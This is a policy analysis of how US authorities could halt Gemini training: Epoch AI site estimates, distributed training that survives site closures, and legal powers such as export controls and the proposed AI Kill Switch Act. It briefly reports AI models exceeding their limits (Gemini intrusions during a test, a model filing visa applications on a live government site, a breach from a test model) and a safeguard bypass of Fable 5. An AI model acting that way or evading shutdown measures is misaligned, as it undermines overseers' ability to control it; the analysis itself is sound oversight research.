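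*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centres can provide. In simulations of training across eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for the conventional one. Training also continued when the team deliberately broke hardware, including whole groups of chips. Models trained with the two methods scored almost the same on benchmarks, 64.1% against 64.4%.

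A 12-billion-weight model is tiny by frontier standards, and some of the most striking figures come from simulations, so Google has not shown that a frontier run would work as well this way. If one does, a halt that relies on location becomes much weaker, because the groups could sit in different states or countries and the run would continue if any one group were lost. The method can also mix chip generations in one run, so older machines that a regulator had ignored could contribute.

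### The American sites

The best public estimates of where Google's AI chips are come from Epoch AI, a research institute. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and databases, then uses models to estimate their power, computing capacity and cost. For Google's sites it works mainly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, because a building that can shed more heat can run more chips. It also uses public records where they exist, such as a draft air-quality permit for Omaha and a notice for a transmission line that would add 100 MW at Columbus in July 2027.

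The figures are for IT power, the most that the computers in a building can draw. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50%, and average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

Google's largest AI site on this measure is in Oklahoma, at 368 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)*. The Ohio campuses together are about twice that size, according to Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster*. The sites around Omaha come next (*Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Council Bluffs (East)*), with *Google Lincoln* an hour's drive away. Three sites in the West are smaller (*Google Mesa*, *Google Storey County* and *Google The Dalles*).

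The table gives Epoch's estimates for these eleven sites, dated between July and October 2026. It expresses computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| State | Sites and IT power (MW) | Total (MW) | Share of power | H100 equivalents | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | New Albany 333, Columbus 303, Lancaster 137 | 773 | 31% | 786,000 | 27% |
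| Nebraska | Omaha 237, Papillion 237, Lincoln 141 | 615 | 25% | 498,000 | 17% |
| Oklahoma | Pryor 368 | 368 | 15% | 637,000 | 22% |
| Iowa | Council Bluffs 237 | 237 | 10% | 339,000 | 12% |
| Arizona | Mesa 183 | 183 | 7% | 290,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | Storey County 161 | 161 | 6% | 134,000 | 5% |
| Oregon | The Dalles 154 | 154 | 6% | 202,000 | 7% |
| All eleven | | 2,491 | 100% | 2,886,000 | 100% |

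Google has spread its chips out more than some of its rivals have. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 1,246 MW, half as much as all eleven Google sites together. An official could stop much of SpaceXAI's training by switching off that site, but no single Google site has more than 15% of the power in the table.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are each estimated at exactly 237 MW because Epoch assumes that each of their nine buildings can draw 79 MW, which is reasonable for buildings of one design but is not a measurement. The estimate for Pryor also looks odd. Epoch lists only fifth-generation TPUs there, yet the site's computing capacity per megawatt is much higher than at sites with similar chips, so either it has newer chips or the estimate is too high.

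SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that Google's sites in Columbus, Ohio, total more than 1,000 MW, with about 500 MW for AI, according to Data Center Richness. Epoch's figures for Columbus and New Albany add up to 636 MW. A building that opened at Columbus in about May 2026 may explain part of the gap, and the two firms may also differ in what they count as AI computing.

A site's power is also a poor guide to its value for training. Papillion and Council Bluffs have the same estimated power, but Council Bluffs has more than three times the computing capacity because its chips are newer. A government that wanted to slow Gemini as much as possible would therefore have to rank sites by their chips, which change every few months.

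The table also doesn't show which of these sites Google DeepMind uses. Epoch marks DeepMind as a "speculative" user of seven of the eleven and names no user for the other four. Google also needs TPUs for Search, advertising and its cloud customers, including Anthropic, so some of this capacity is used for those instead. An order that closed a site would affect all of its users, and Google would choose which of them to move first.

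Google's data centres used 30.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Thomas's *Google's Data Center Power Strategy in the Era of AI*. That is an average of about 3,500 MW across all Google services. Including cooling and idle time, the eleven AI sites would now average between 1,800 and 3,000 MW.

Epoch AI projects that Google will expand its sites at Columbus, Omaha, Lincoln and Storey County. Its *Google Cedar Rapids* covers a new 261 MW campus in Iowa, where Epoch AI expected the first building to open at the end of December 2026. Together these projects would add about 780 MW by the autumn of 2028, nearly three-quarters of it in Nebraska and Iowa.

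### How little electricity the London company uses

DeepMind Technologies Limited reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 0.84 MW. This figure includes heating bought for its offices, and the company estimated part of the total because it had less actual data than the year before.

A pod of Google's Ironwood chips uses far more than that. On 31 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, at 125,600 Ironwood chips and 210 MW. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a pod of 9,216 chips needs about 15 MW. All the energy the London company used, including heating, would have run about 500 of these chips, or a twentieth of a pod.

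The gap is wider still for a large campus such as New Albany, which has an estimated capacity of 333 MW. At typical levels of use, it would average 200 to 266 MW and use the London company's annual total in 28 to 37 hours.

At the same rate of 1.7 kilowatts per chip, the 134,000-chip cluster Google Cloud claims would need about 225 MW, roughly the capacity of the Omaha campus. The million-chip cluster it claims would need about 1,700 MW, more than four times the capacity of Pryor. TPU 8t chips probably use more power than Ironwood chips, so a million-chip cluster would take up most of the eleven American sites.

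The UK company's energy figure of 7.4 million kilowatt-hours covers only the operations it controls, so it leaves out any data centre that belongs to another Google subsidiary. The calculation confirms what the company's accounts suggested, that the company runs no training site of its own, but it doesn't show how much computing Google has in Britain.

### Britain and the rest of the world

Google opened a large data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025. It cost about $1 billion, and Google described it as supporting services such as Cloud, Search and Maps. Its power capacity can be roughly estimated from the cost. Epoch's figures for Google's American sites work out at about $38 million per megawatt including chips, which would make Waltham Cross about 26 MW. If the $1 billion paid only for the land, buildings, power and cooling, a common rule of thumb of around $10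 million per megawatt would give 100 MW. The actual capacity is probably between the two, or 1% to 4% of the American total, and not all of it is necessarily used for AI chips.

Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* listed no British zones in March 2026. Twelve of its seventeen zones were in the United States, and the others were in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and Chile. Only American zones offered Ironwood, the newest generation on the list. The list covers TPUs that customers can rent, so it does not rule out British chips that Google keeps for its own use, but it is still a useful guide to where the company has put its TPUs.

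The number of zones does not show how many chips each one holds, so any figure for the American share of Google's AI computing is a guess. If all of Google's foreign sites had 300 MW for AI between them, about as much as one of the bigger American campuses, the United States would have 89% of the total. If they had 1,000 MW, it would have 71%. Epoch covers American sites best, so a share towards the lower end is more plausible than the table alone suggests. Britain's share would be a few per cent at most on either assumption.

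| Location | Estimated IT power for AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,500 MW at eleven sites | Satellite images, permits and chip models |
| United Kingdom | 0 to 100 MW | Construction cost; Google has not confirmed AI chips there |
| Rest of the world | 300 to 1,000 MW | Assumption, for illustration |

### How a request reaches Gemini

Serving is spread more widely than training. When someone in Manchester asks the Gemini app a question, the request enters Google's network at a nearby point. Software then sends it to a data centre with the right model loaded and chips to spare, which may or may not be in Britain. The chips there generate the answer and send it back. An answer from Iowa looks the same to the user as one from the Netherlands, though their arrival times differ by a fraction of a second.

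Each of these data centres needs a copy of the weights. A trillion weights might take up one terabyte when stored for serving, at one byte each. TPU 8i, the serving version of Google's newest chip, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so four chips could hold the whole model, though Google would use many more for speed and to keep track of long conversations. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. If a region closed, Google could easily copy the model elsewhere, but it would have more trouble finding enough idle chips to run it.

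Gupta and Mugazambi describe the TPU 8i as a chip for both serving and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Google could move those chips between serving customers and training as demand changed, which makes it harder for a halt order to single out the training machines.

Some customers, such as banks and public bodies, may need their data to stay in Britain. Since 2024, Google Cloud has offered to store and process data within the country for some of its smaller Flash models. To do this, Google must keep a copy of those models' weights in Britain, along with chips that can run them. British officers could reach those weights and chips, but they would reach only a smaller model, and Google holds other copies abroad.

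Business customers choose between a regional address, which keeps requests in one place, and a global one, which lets Google send them wherever it has capacity. If Britain shut down the machines there that run Gemini, requests to the global address would automatically go to other countries. Customers who had chosen a British address would lose the service until they agreed to send their data abroad.

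A smaller version of this has already happened. In July 2022, during a record heatwave, the cooling failed in a building that houses part of Google's London cloud region, and engineers shut down some of the machines to protect them. Customers who depended on those machines lost service, but Google's operations elsewhere continued. In June 2025, a fault in the software that checks permissions for Google Cloud requests disrupted services around the world for hours. Disabling Google's shared software, which Google controls, would stop more of its operations than closing any one of its buildings.

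### What switching off the sites would do

If an authority cut the power to one site, such as Pryor, during a training run spread over several sites, the controlling program could probably drop the missing chips and continue more slowly. Google has demonstrated this for groups of chips within a run, and for larger groups in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, but not for a whole campus in a frontier run. If the recovery failed, or if the whole run was at Pryor, engineers would restart it elsewhere from the last saved copy. At 100 gigabits per second, moving the imaginary model's 12 terabytes would take 16 minutes. Google would then have to take chips from other work, which would cost it money or annoy customers, but it could do that within hours.

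The training data could take much longer to move. Gupta and Mugazambi mention datasets of a hundred petabytes, which would take about three months to move at the same speed. Google would avoid this delay if it already kept copies at several sites, as a careful operator would, or if it restarted with the part of the data it had elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell what data Google keeps at each site, which is one of the facts an authority would most need to know.

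Closing every site in Ohio would remove 31% of the estimated power and 27% of the computing. A run that depended on the Columbus cluster would have to move to another state, and Google would have less capacity for its other work. Nebraska could cut off Omaha and Papillion, but closing the whole cluster around Omaha would also require Iowa to act, because Council Bluffs is in Iowa.

If every American site closed at once, the largest training runs would stop, because nowhere else is likely to have enough of the newest chips. Google could still train abroad on a smaller scale. Google Cloud lists TPU v5p, the chip on which Google trained Gemini 2.5, in its Dutch region, but does not give the quantity. If the foreign sites had 300 MW in total, they could power about 19 Ironwood pods. Google would have to choose between training and serving the app's hundreds of millions of users, who would be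 competing for between a tenth and a third of the normal capacity. It would probably impose strict limits on users and switch many of them to smaller models.

An abrupt shutdown of every site would lose more training progress than a planned one. To recover quickly from faults, Google keeps spare copies of a model in the memory of other chips, and those copies disappear when the power goes off everywhere. Training would have to resume from the last copy on permanent storage. Google has not published how often it saves to permanent storage during a frontier run. With a few hours' notice, engineers could save a fresh copy and lose almost no progress.

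The times below are estimates, and they assume that the authority closes the sites but does not order Google to stop training.

| Switched off | Training | Serving | Time before training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | Slows, or restarts elsewhere | Moves to other sites; few users notice | Minutes to two days |
| All sites in Ohio | May have to move to another state, with fewer chips for other work | Slower at busy times; some regional customers lose service | One day to two weeks |
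| All US sites | Largest runs stop; smaller runs possible abroad | Severe limits for most users worldwide | Several days to two weeks after the power returns |

The estimate for all US sites allows time for grid operators to restore large loads gradually and for engineers to find machines that fail on restart. If the power did not return, Google would need well over a year to rebuild the lost capacity abroad, unless it could rent suitable capacity from others. That assumes it began on the first day and could get the chips. Epoch's estimates for Omaha suggest that a building takes about 20 months from foundations to opening, and converting an existing warehouse at Pryor took at least 19 months.

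## US emergency and national security powers

The largest Gemini runs depend on data centres in the United States. Only American officers could enter them, and they would need a legal basis to do so. As of December 2026, no federal statute lets an official halt the training of an AI model because it is dangerous. A president who wanted to stop Google DeepMind would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for embargoes, wartime shortages, radio stations and sensitive exports.

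The need for a statute comes from the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the steel mills because their workers were about to strike. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Judges still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when Congress has rejected it. An order to Alphabet that relied only on the president's role as commander in chief would closely resemble Truman's.

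The table lists the main candidates. The times are estimates, except that an export order did take effect within hours in June 2026.

| Power | Whom it binds | Fastest use | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act) | Anyone handling controlled US technology, in any country | Hours, by letter | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per wilful violation |
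| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Days, once the president declares an emergency | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per wilful violation |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Companies and individuals in the US | Days to weeks | Up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Operators of communications facilities | Days, once the president issues a proclamation | Usually up to one year in prison; $5,000 fine for a company |
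| Supply-chain exclusion | Federal agencies and their contractors | Weeks, or less in urgent cases | Loss of government business |

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Its older models stayed online.

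The two sides disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the company had seen a demonstration but received no written details, and it described the method as asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix the flaws.

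Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company has an interest in saying so, but if no laboratory can make a model impossible to trick, as Anthropic suspects, Commerce could find similar grounds for acting against almost any new Gemini model.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. This was only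 a request, but OpenAI had just seen that refusing one could lead to export controls.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order against Anthropic the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order is the best evidence of what a similar one would do to Google. It removed a finished product from sale worldwide in one evening but did not require Anthropic to stop training anything.

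### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge. It normally lists the items that need a licence, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. Commerce used one of these letters against Anthropic.

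Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and green card holders are exempt.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited its power to put interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, so British customers lost access too. Commerce did not explain which military intelligence use it had in mind.

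The bigger problem is that a user who types a question and reads the answer may not have received any technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The software rules support the same conclusion. Giving a foreigner in the US a program's source code (the version people write) can be a deemed export, but giving them its object code (the version a computer runs) is not, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. Commerce's best reply is that someone could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But distillation is also a laborious way to work backwards, so the comparison with object code weakens the government's case.

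Rozenshtein is slightly more favorable to the government and calls the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. He thinks controls on weights fit the law best, because the weights are the technology itself, and he sees an argument for controlling particular dangerous outputs. He doubts that the law supports controlling all access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. He notes that the House would have had little reason to pass the bill if the law already covered such use.

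*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule covers chips, so it doesn't settle the question of models, but it shows that the department is prepared to regulate remote use before Congress finishes legislating.

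No court settled the point while the June order was in force. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Another challenger would be at a disadvantage because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The challenger would have to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

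### How an export order could cut off London

An order aimed at Google DeepMind's staff would have a firmer legal basis than the one against Anthropic's customers because researchers, unlike those customers, see the code, and some work directly with the weights.

Suppose the Commerce Department sent Google LLC a letter requiring a licence to export the weights of its newest Gemini model, the code that trains it and the technical knowledge needed to build it. Google could not send the weights to its data centres in Britain or the Netherlands without a licence. The rules still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so Google could also need permission to move copies that were already abroad.

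The London researchers would lose access to the shared code. Opening a controlled file from London exports it from the United States, so even an American working there would need a licence. Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner also counts as releasing it, so a video call in which engineers in California explained the next model's design to their London colleagues would be an export to Britain.

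In theory, a London researcher could start a job on chips in Ohio and see only a graph of its progress, without any weights or code leaving the United States. By the Harvard Law Review's reasoning, that might not be an export. Google's lawyers would be unlikely to test the idea, because the penalty for a wilful violation includes prison and the executives at risk live in the United States. Google would probably suspend the researchers' accounts first and apply for licences afterwards.

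Training in the United States could continue throughout. American citizens and green card holders could still use the code, the weights and the chips. The London office would lose access, and so would foreign employees in Mountain View without green cards. Google does not publish how many such employees work in Mountain View.

The middle estimate is 6,000 staff, with 1,200 in London. If another 1,000 work in other foreign offices, 3,800 are in the US. If 30% of those 3,800 were foreigners without green cards, the order would shut out about 3,340 people, or 56% of the laboratory. If 10% were, it would shut out 43%. The 30% and 10% figures are guesses, but in either case the order would do far more damage than closing the London office. Large runs might pause for some days while Google worked out who could still look after them.

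Rozenshtein warns that an export control on model weights could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted the order. At Google DeepMind, that would include safety researchers in London. The Commerce Department could limit the damage by granting licences to individuals or to the whole office. This makes export controls unusually flexible, since Washington could cut off the London office and readmit its safety team within days.

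London staff could keep working with the open Gemma models and anything in the scientific literature, because the rules exempt published technology. They could also do new research that used none of the controlled material, although keeping it separate would be hard after three years of shared code.

Britain has resisted American export orders before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying American-designed equipment, including turbines, for a Soviet gas pipeline. The UK government ordered four companies to ignore the ban, and the United States dropped it that November. But those companies had the turbines in their own factories. A British minister could order Google UK to keep its researchers working on Gemini, but if a US order had cut off their access to Google's systems, the minister could not make an administrator in California restore it.

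### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the law behind most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency, he can block or prohibit almost any kind of transaction. The act is awkward to use for halting an American laboratory because the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

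An attempt by foreign spies to steal Gemini's weights could meet the first condition, but a Gemini model breaking out of a test in Ohio by itself probably would not.

The second condition, a foreign interest in the property, is easier to meet for DeepMind's work in London than for a training run in Ohio. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company, so a president could forbid Google LLC from buying its research, though the order would also have to cover Google's other British subsidiaries. A run in Ohio uses chips, power and weights that American companies own. Foreigners hold Alphabet shares, but a court would be unlikely to accept that as enough, because the Act would then cover almost every large business in the country.

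In February 2026 the Supreme Court gave judges another reason for caution. Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" importation, to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* the court held, six to three, that this power did not include imposing tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over a power of vast economic importance.

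The ruling does not affect embargoes, because the Act gives the president power to "prohibit" transactions. But it would help Alphabet if a president claimed that a sanctions law allowed him to run the domestic AI industry.

The Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Google would argue that Gemini's answers are informational materials too. The exemption would help Google less against an order to stop buying hardware. Most TPUs are made in Taiwan, so a president could use the Act to block imports of new ones. Google could still train on the chips it already had, so it would fall behind only as its rivals installed newer ones.

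### A power to allocate, used to forbid

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering a training run that Americans carry out on American machines. Title I lets the president make companies fill defence orders first, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure, so defending banks or power grids from an AI-assisted attack could qualify.

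The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act allow an allocation order to require a company to stop making an item or to leave particular facilities unused. An official could therefore try to order Google to stop using certain pods for training, or to use them for defence work.

There is a wartime precedent for a complete halt. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed America's non-essential gold mines under an earlier allocation law, in the hope that the miners would move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. The owners went to court for compensation, and in 1958 the Supreme Court rejected their claim in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*

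The gold mine closures are an imperfect comparison for halting Gemini, because they were meant to free scarce workers for another purpose, whereas a safety halt would leave the chips idle. The Act also forbids the government to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defence. A president could meet these objections by diverting the chips to defence work, such as finding flaws in government software. But that work would also use an AI model, possibly the same one that prompted the halt.

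Title I is also temporary. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026, so any later order depends on another renewal. The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for Alphabet, but the threat of a year in prison would matter to the executives who signed the refusal.

The Defense Production Act may be more useful for gathering information. Section 705 lets the government demand business records, which could show where a Gemini run was taking place. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With the section in force, officials could ask for the list of sites, chips and backup copies they would need to draft a halt order.

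### Closing the network

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. The president can use this power over radio in any national emergency, but over wires, which would include the cables between data centres, only in a war or under the threat of one. An AI accident inside Google would not meet that test unless a foreign enemy was involved.

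The section is better suited to cutting off public access to Gemini than to stopping training. Gemini needs a network connection to answer the public, so closing Google's links would cut off access even if every chip kept running. A training run inside one building exchanges its data over short internal cables, and Google's staff on site could keep it going. A run spread over several campuses would be more exposed, because its chips exchange data over long-distance links. Google's lawyers would have trouble arguing that those links are not wire communication, but they would have a much better argument that the section does not extend to the chips at either end.

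Closing the links would also take down Search, Gmail and the cloud services of thousands of businesses unless officials could separate Gemini's traffic from the rest. Only Google's engineers know how to do that.

### Supply-chain exclusion and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the US government can refuse to buy from a supplier it considers a security risk and can bar its contractors from using that supplier's products in government work. Neither provision lets the government order the supplier to stop its own business.

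The Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted permission for any lawful use, which Google gave the Pentagon two months later. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also claimed that no military contractor could do any business with it.

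Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Rozenshtein, who calls the designation legally dubious, wrote in mid-June that Anthropic was still fighting it in court.

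The designation did not stop Anthropic from training and releasing new frontier models, including Fable 5. It would be even less likely to stop Google's frontier work, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and owns its chips and data centres. Hegseth's wider claim would have been more dangerous to Anthropic, which rents computing from Amazon and Google, both military contractors. If courts had accepted that claim, Anthropic could have lost access to this computing. Google does not rely on rented computing in the same way, though it does depend on chip manufacturers and electricity companies that may have defence contracts.

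### How quickly a court could step in

If the government ordered a halt, Alphabet could ask a court to suspend it the same day. When Truman seized the steel mills, one judge refused to block the seizure on the first day, and another blocked it after 21 days. An appeals court restored it a day later, and the mills went back to their owners when the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after Truman's order. In the TikTok case, a judge blocked part of the ban nine days after Commerce published it, a few hours before that part was due to take effect. Anthropic won its injunction 17 days after suing.

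These cases favour a government that wants only a short halt. A two-week pause in a training run could end before a judge ruled. A year-long halt to training would face a ruling within about a month, and Alphabet could afford to appeal to the Supreme Court. Judges generally defer to the president on secret intelligence, so much would depend on whether the government had evidence it could show them.

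Alphabet might argue that a halt violates its freedom of speech. Courts have protected computer code as speech in some cases, but an order to leave a chip idle targets what a machine does, regardless of the message in its output. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, even though 170 million Americans used it to communicate. Congress had passed that law after years of debate, however, and a halt order based on an old statute might get less deference. Anthropic succeeded in March because it had evidence of the government's motive. If a president halted Gemini a week after Google executives had criticised him, Google would have a similar case.

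The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. That would affect the cost of a halt more than its timing, because owners usually claim the money afterwards. The gold miners received no compensation, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so judges had to weigh the circumstances. Alphabet's claim would be stronger if the government took over the pods and used them itself.

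### What the administration wants

The legal powers matter only if someone is willing to use them. In late September 2026, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In December he still held that nobody could put the brakes on AI development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Yet three months before the September remarks, his administration had taken a leading American model offline. His opposition to a general slowdown did not prevent an order against one company over one alleged flaw, and a halt aimed at Google would be more likely to start with a similar order than with a general slowdown.

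On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and hacking.

The Force has worked mainly on incidents so far. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports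 that Clayton said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". In the same interview he said the government was "not holding people back from making these developments".

The Force met Google and five other companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the voluntary White House accord, under which they are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A separate Justice Department task force, launched in November, targets foreign states and criminals who misuse the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). None of these steps created a power to stop a training run. Faster reports would help officials who already had such a power, because they would learn of an incident like the Gemini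 intrusions in May before the newspapers did.

### Bills that would create a halt power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

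Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. A company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Gemini as a whole could well pass both tests. But Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October 2026, earned nothing in 2025, so if "system" means a single model, the bill would not cover Google's newest and strongest models in their first year.

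The bill also leaves out much frontier work. It applies to systems that companies offer to outsiders, so a model still in training would be exempt. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably leave out Gemini's three intrusions during Irregular's test. Even the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

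The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. Alphabet's planned AI spending for 2026 is about $560 million a day, so the fine would add less than 4%. A company that believed it was about to overtake its rivals might pay that for a few weeks.

Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it does not become law by then, he would have to introduce it again in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lieu will be part of their House leadership. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to pass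 a halt power over Trump's objection.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is less drastic. It would make the largest developers publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Officials would learn more about Google's work, but the bill would not give them the power to shut it down.

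Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban's effect on Google would depend on its definition of superintelligence, because Google would surely argue that Gemini falls short.

### Whether existing law is enough

Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, makes the case for existing law in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern things with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. The June order supports her view, since Commerce needed no new statute and Anthropic obeyed within hours. A defender of existing law could add that the government can combine its powers, using an export letter to stop foreign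 access, a demand for records under the Defense Production Act and an allocation order for the pods.

Lieu disagrees. He wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Rozenshtein objects to the lack of standards. The June letter rested on disputed technical facts and came amid a personal quarrel between the company and the administration, and no law said how dangerous a model had to be or what evidence the government needed. He argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to write those rules.

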